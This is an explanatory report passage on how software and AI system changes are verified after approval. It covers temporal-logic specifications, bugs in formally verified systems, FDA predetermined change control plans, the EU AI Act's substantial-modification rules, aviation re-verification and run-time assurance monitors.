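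In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) collected 450 translations of 15 requirements from real software documents, using six models. To help non-experts check the formulas, they had the models explain which words in each requirement correspond to which parts of the formula, and they discuss software that draws formulas as timelines. Their research questions concern the models' accuracy and consistency, so the study doesn't show whether these aids help people find mistakes. In the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, no system had a rate of errors in meaning below 10 percent on open-ended tasks.

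### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Even if the approver understands every formula, a check can pass for the wrong reasons. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of a service or its data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs of correctness. The researchers found 16 bugs:

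| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool reported that a program had passed when the prover had in fact crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once |

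More than eight months of searching, including a specific search for protocol bugs, found none in the verified protocols. Over one year, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems were larger and had many more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the proofs prevented errors in the parts they covered.

The missing requirement in IronFleet resembles the faulty dose formula. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's program correctly ignored the second copy, although the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently.

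An approved program can have useful behavior that its specification doesn't require, as with the network whose filtering rule nobody had written down. Someone who reviewed the original IronFleet might have approved it partly because it ignored duplicate requests, and a repair could remove that feature without anyone noticing.

The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the verified program's surroundings. For instance, Verdi relied on a single network read returning a whole request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Such errors are especially relevant to repairs during execution, which are often needed because the surroundings have stopped behaving as expected.

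Fonseca and colleagues argue that verification still adds a layer of protection. A verified component can violate a verified property only if its developers make one mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. This protection is weaker when software generates the repairs. A repair loop like TraceFix's discards candidates until one passes, so if the specification has a gap, the loop may keep a candidate that passes only because of the gap.

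### Testing a rule before approving it

People who review individual plans also make mistakes, perhaps more when a robot is waiting for their answer, whereas a hospital can spend weeks on a rule, have several people test it, and then use it for every later repair. Fonseca and colleagues recommend reusing specifications across projects as one way to gain confidence in them.

They also recommend negative testing, which means breaking a program on purpose to see whether verification fails. They built a tool that disables random parts of a program. Across three IronFleet functions, the average number of attempts needed to find a change that switched off duplicate removal and still passed verification ranged from 18 to 8,015. A hospital could test the dose rule this way by submitting a plan with two doses. If the check accepted that dangerous plan, people could see the mistake without reading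 the formula, but someone would have to think of trying two doses.

Software can suggest such examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which shows users examples of what their formula means so they can compare it with what they intended. The researchers found it useful themselves, despite their background in logic. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could automatically show reviewers runs that only just satisfy the rules.

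Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let people define a rule without reading any formulas. The user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable. The software keeps a list of formulas consistent with all the labels so far, finds a run that two of them classify differently, and shows it to the user to label.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The software shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which that formula allows. The user rejects the run, and this label eliminates the formula. The software finds the right rule after 16 labels, with one hint in ordinary language.

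The method identified all 36 rules in the main tests when it compared every remaining formula. On average, it needed fewer than seven labels beyond the ten it started with, even though there were up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. But the labels came from a simulated user, a program that already knew the right answers. A person might mislabel a run, and because the software discards every formula that disagrees with a label, one mistake could eliminate the correct rule.

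### Reviewing rules and reviewing plans

None of these studies directly compares people who review a specification with people who review the plans made under it. The closest evidence comes from asking people whether a single run satisfies a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, surveyed people at a symposium on temporal logic. Respondents got 8 percent of these questions wrong, compared with 20 percent of their descriptions of formulas and 34 percent of the formulas they wrote. Students also did best with single runs.

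This suggests that people find a concrete run easier to judge than a general rule, which would favour reviewing the repaired plan. However, a yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly, and the runs were short. The participants also compared each run with a formula, while someone reviewing a plan has to compare it with what the hospital wants. If the repair changes a controller that reacts to people, there may be far too many possible runs to review one by one.

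A direct experiment could show one group faulty rules and another group the harmful repairs those rules allow, then count how many faults each group misses. It would also have to account for how long a mistake lasts, because overlooking a second dose in one plan endangers one patient, while a faulty dose rule allows the same repair for every patient until someone corrects it.

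## When regulators allow a change without a new approval

US medical device law, the European Union's AI Act and aviation rules all allow, in some form, certain systems to change after approval without a new regulatory decision about each change. In each case someone sets limits beforehand. The three regimes differ in who sets the limits and how anyone finds out whether a change stayed within them.

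### A change plan for a medical device

In the United States, a manufacturer needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most medical devices above low risk. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. This process works better for a device whose design changes every few years than for software that its maker retrains every few months.

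Since December 2022, federal law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make when it applies for authorization. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts:

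- A description of the planned modifications, including the performance the device must reach after each one.
- A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each modification, and what results count as a pass.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews all this before anyone knows how the retrained software will behave. It approves a method, as people do when they approve the underwater vehicle's controller before a mission.

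A plan doesn't give a manufacturer blanket permission to improve its software. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). *Small Change* also raises the question of whether the FDA will reject a manufacturer's plan if inspections have found that it controls design changes poorly. That would make sense, because the manufacturer runs the protocol itself.

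According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a significant change still needs a new submission if the plan doesn't cover it or if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. If a new version fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan generally needs a submission too, since otherwise a manufacturer could lower the pass mark after a bad result. If a change is too small to need a submission even without a plan, the manufacturer documents it in its own records.

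### Retraining an ultrasound guide

The FDA authorized one of these plans in February 2020, before the law mentioned them. The plan covered Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In the main study, nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists judged that 98.8 percent of the scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle.

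The FDA's regulation for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must identify how large a change in the technical specifications or approved uses could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also give the measurements, pass marks and methods of analysis for testing the changes it covers.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain the software on more scans of patients with obesity, whose hearts are harder to image. If the plan lists this change, the manufacturer retrains the software, runs the agreed tests, records the results and releases the new version if it passes. If the new version does better on these patients but misses the pass mark for everyone else, the manufacturer has to keep the old one or try again. Adding heart failure diagnosis would require a new submission however good the test results are, because diagnosis is a different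 use.

### Substantial modifications in the EU

The FDA's plans list changes that a manufacturer may make. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead defines the changes, called substantial modifications, that require a new assessment. The definition matters mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI safety component in a medical device. Before selling such a system, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

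Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose:

substantial = ¬planned ∧ (compliance affected ∨ purpose changed).

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed these changes during the conformity assessment, so a note that "the model will improve over time" wouldn't be enough.

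The boundary is still unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify:

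- The retailer retrains the software on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts between demographic groups.
- The personnel department changes the scoring weights through a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The answer in these cases depends heavily on what the initial assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define that assessment's scope broadly. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from that reading, gave support or input to CERRE's series of papers, although CERRE states that its work is independent.

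The Commission's general guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide, lets a manufacturer doing a new assessment skip tests of aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This is a legal form of incremental re-verification, and it likewise depends on knowing what the change affects.

A new assessment does not always involve a decision by an outsider. Under Article 43, providers of most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, assess their own systems. A provider that substantially modifies its hiring software would therefore repeat its own assessment. For products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves an independent certifier.

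### Delayed rules and a robot under another law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It left the definition of substantial modification and Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws. The postponement doesn't cover the section containing Article 43, but there is little to test in a conformity assessment until the requirements apply.

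High-risk systems already on the market by those dates have to meet the requirements only if their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed, because a significant improvement would make all the requirements apply.

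If a hospital substantially modifies another provider's high-risk diagnostic system, the hospital becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider has to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing. Without such records, the hospital would have few earlier results to reuse. But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

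The hospital's delivery robot would probably count as machinery, which the amendments moved out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add AI safety requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over doesn't include Article 43. However, the machinery regulation has a similar definition of substantial modification, which applies from January 2027. The robot's maker would have to check that definition to find out whether a new navigation system needs a fresh assessment.

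General-purpose agents fit the scheme least well. As CERRE notes, they usually have no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so regulators have no approved baseline to compare a change with. An office assistant that gains access to personnel files might start comparing job candidates even though no one decided to use it for hiring.

### A harmless update with effects elsewhere

CERRE also describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. System D allocates beds, partly using C's output.

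The vendor of system A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so the update probably isn't substantial. But suppose system C monitors patients closely if A estimates their risk at 10 percent or more, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 11 to 9 percent. The new estimate may be more accurate, but system C now switches to its looser alarm settings, which its vendor tested on patients whom the old version of A had scored below 10 percent.

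System C now behaves differently, although nobody has changed it. The software contracts described earlier would prevent this if A's vendor had guaranteed a property of A's scores that C's vendor could rely on, and had checked the update against that guarantee. Guaranteeing accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, since the update improved accuracy. CERRE regards it as an open question how to locate a substantial modification among several connected systems under the Act, and who should be responsible for it.

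### Changing certified aircraft software

Aviation regulators have sorted changes by their effects for longer. Under US rules, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major. For a major change, the company must submit its evidence to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For a minor change, the company can get approval before submitting any data, using a method the FAA accepts.

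Engineers carry out a change impact analysis to find out what a software change could affect. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires them to do this analysis and re-verify whatever the change affects. They trace the changed code back to its requirements and forward to its tests. They also look for effects through shared data, execution order, memory and timing.

Tracing the code isn't enough, because a change can also affect timing. Suppose one processor runs an altitude warning and a weather display in a 20-millisecond cycle, and together they need 18 milliseconds. An update to the display adds 3 milliseconds. The two functions now need 21 milliseconds, so the warning may come late, even though its code hasn't changed and its logic is still correct. An analysis that followed only the links between functions and their requirements would miss this, just as Ding and Shang's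 verifier would miss a dependency that wasn't in its graph.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal methods for some of this verification. A proof can replace particular reviews, analyses and tests if the notation has a precise mathematical meaning, the method never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and the developers justify every assumption. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests on software for the A380.

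Under DO-333, developers can claim credit for a proof towards specific objectives, but the rest of the certification process still applies. They must also test the software on the actual computer, because a proof about a program relies on a model of the hardware. When the software changes, an old proof keeps its credit only if the change impact analysis shows that its premises still hold. A computer may redo a proof in a few minutes, which makes formal methods attractive for software that changes often, but someone still has to classify the change and accept the evidence.

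### Putting a trusted monitor around an untrusted function

Some functions are too complex to verify this way, such as a neural network that plans a drone's route. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, describes run-time assurance for such functions. A trusted monitor watches the aircraft, and if the complex function is about to take it outside safe limits, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function, which might make the drone hover, turn back or land. This resembles a shield, except that the recovery function usually takes over completely instead of replacing a single action.

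Developers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the standard required for the hazard. The complex function can meet a lower standard because the other three are designed to contain its errors. Developers may therefore be tempted to update the complex function freely.

Whether an update is safe depends on what the monitor assumes. Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary. If it flies at speed v, takes t seconds to react and slows down at a rate a, it needs a distance of

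vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, this is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. The engineers therefore set the monitor to intervene 60 metres from the boundary. A new route planner then flies the drone at 30 metres per second, at which it needs 127.5 metres to stop. The monitor and the recovery function work exactly as before, and the drone still crosses the boundary. A monitor that calculated the distance from the current speed would avoid this fault.

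An update can also make the planner trigger the recovery function more often. If recovery fails once in 10,000 attempts and the old planner triggers it once every 1,000 flight hours, recovery fails about once in 10 million hours. If the new planner triggers it every 10 hours, recovery fails about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

F3269 doesn't itself give anyone permission to change the complex function. The function is still part of the aircraft's approved design, so the authority's rules on changes apply. Run-time assurance can greatly reduce the verification that a change requires if the following conditions hold:

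- The safety argument covers anything the complex function could output, including outputs the old version never produced.
- The change leaves the monitor, switch and recovery function alone, and can't starve them of sensor data or processor time.
- The new version doesn't trigger recovery more often than the safety argument allows.
- The monitor covers every hazard for which people were relying on the old version's good behaviour.

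The last condition is easy to miss. If a route planner starts sending flights low over a school playground, a monitor that enforces the boundary won't prevent it.

The AI Act doesn't directly change any of this in Europe. It leaves aircraft certification to aviation law. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with existing certification arrangements.

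### How the three regimes compare

| | US medical devices | EU AI Act | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA authorizes them | The provider, with an outside certifier for some products | The authority defines major and minor changes and accepts the company's method |
| Evidence for a permitted change | Results from the tests in the protocol | Evidence that the change stayed within what the provider assessed | A change impact analysis and new verification of whatever the change affects |
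| Records | Changes and test results in the manufacturer's quality system, with updated labelling | Technical documentation and automatic logs of the system's operation | The exact software version, with its changes and known problems |

The AI Act requires logs that help people identify situations that could amount to a substantial modification. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months. The logs would be useful when a system repairs its plan during execution with nobody watching. In run-time assurance, a record of each time the recovery function took over would serve a similar purpose.

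A formal proof isn't enough by itself in aviation, for the FDA, or under the AI Act. Aviation comes closest to accepting one alone, because DO-333 specifies what a proof can replace. A manufacturer could propose a proof as part of an FDA protocol, for instance to show that an infusion pump never exceeds a maximum dose. But most planned changes to AI devices concern accuracy on patients, which the manufacturer has to measure. Under the AI Act, a proof could support a claim of robustness, but it couldn't show that the training data represent the people the system will be used on.

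### Whether to authorize more changes in advance

The main argument for using these arrangements more widely is that delay also harms people. While a manufacturer waits for permission to correct a device that performs badly on one group of patients, hospitals keep using the faulty version. CERRE similarly argues that a broad definition of substantial modification under the AI Act could discourage companies from improving their systems. Agreeing on the tests beforehand also stops a manufacturer from choosing them after seeing the results.

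However, a plan has to describe the changes in advance, and an executor usually repairs its plan because something unexpected has happened. A hospital could authorize detours around blocked corridors, but it would struggle to list every repair its robot might need. Run-time assurance handles surprises better because it limits what the aircraft can do, whatever the new function proposes. It works only for hazards that a monitor can detect in time and a recovery function can avert. A run-time monitor could not catch a hiring system slowly becoming less fair, for example, because no single decision would show the problem.

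Preparing a plan also takes work that may be wasted. JD Supra advises device manufacturers to weigh the benefits of a plan against those of launching without one and submitting changes later. A company that doesn't yet know how its product will develop might reasonably wait.

The more serious objection is that many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a device detects 95 percent of cases of a disease, and its plan allows each update to lower this by up to one percentage point in exchange for fewer false alarms. If the manufacturer compares every update with the version before it, ten permitted updates could bring the detection rate down to 85 percent. If m₀ is the approved performance, mₖ the performance after k updates and ε the permitted drop, the rule

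mₖ ≥ mₖ₋₁ − ε

guarantees only that mₖ ≥ m₀ − kε. Comparing every version with the approved one, so that mₖ ≥ m₀ − ε, prevents this. Checking each repair against a fixed temporal-logic rule has the same advantage, but only for what the rule covers. A robot could obey the washing rule after every repair while its rounds became a little noisier each time.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass, even with a fixed pass mark. If each unacceptable version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and a manufacturer tests 20 of them, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A plan that limits the number of attempts, or requires a stricter test after several failures, would reduce this risk.

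US device law and the FDA's guidance partly address the accumulation of changes. The impact assessment should cover the effect of each planned modification and of all of them together. When another manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its product with an existing device, it has to compare it with the version the FDA originally authorized, so changes made under one company's plan don't become the starting point for the next company's device.

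For the AI Act, CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. CERRE is cautious about the added burden, but the review could take fairly little work if the provider kept the approved version and ran it and the current one on the same cases. The hospital could replay a month of its robot's deliveries under the original plan and the current one, then show the differences to whoever approved the original.
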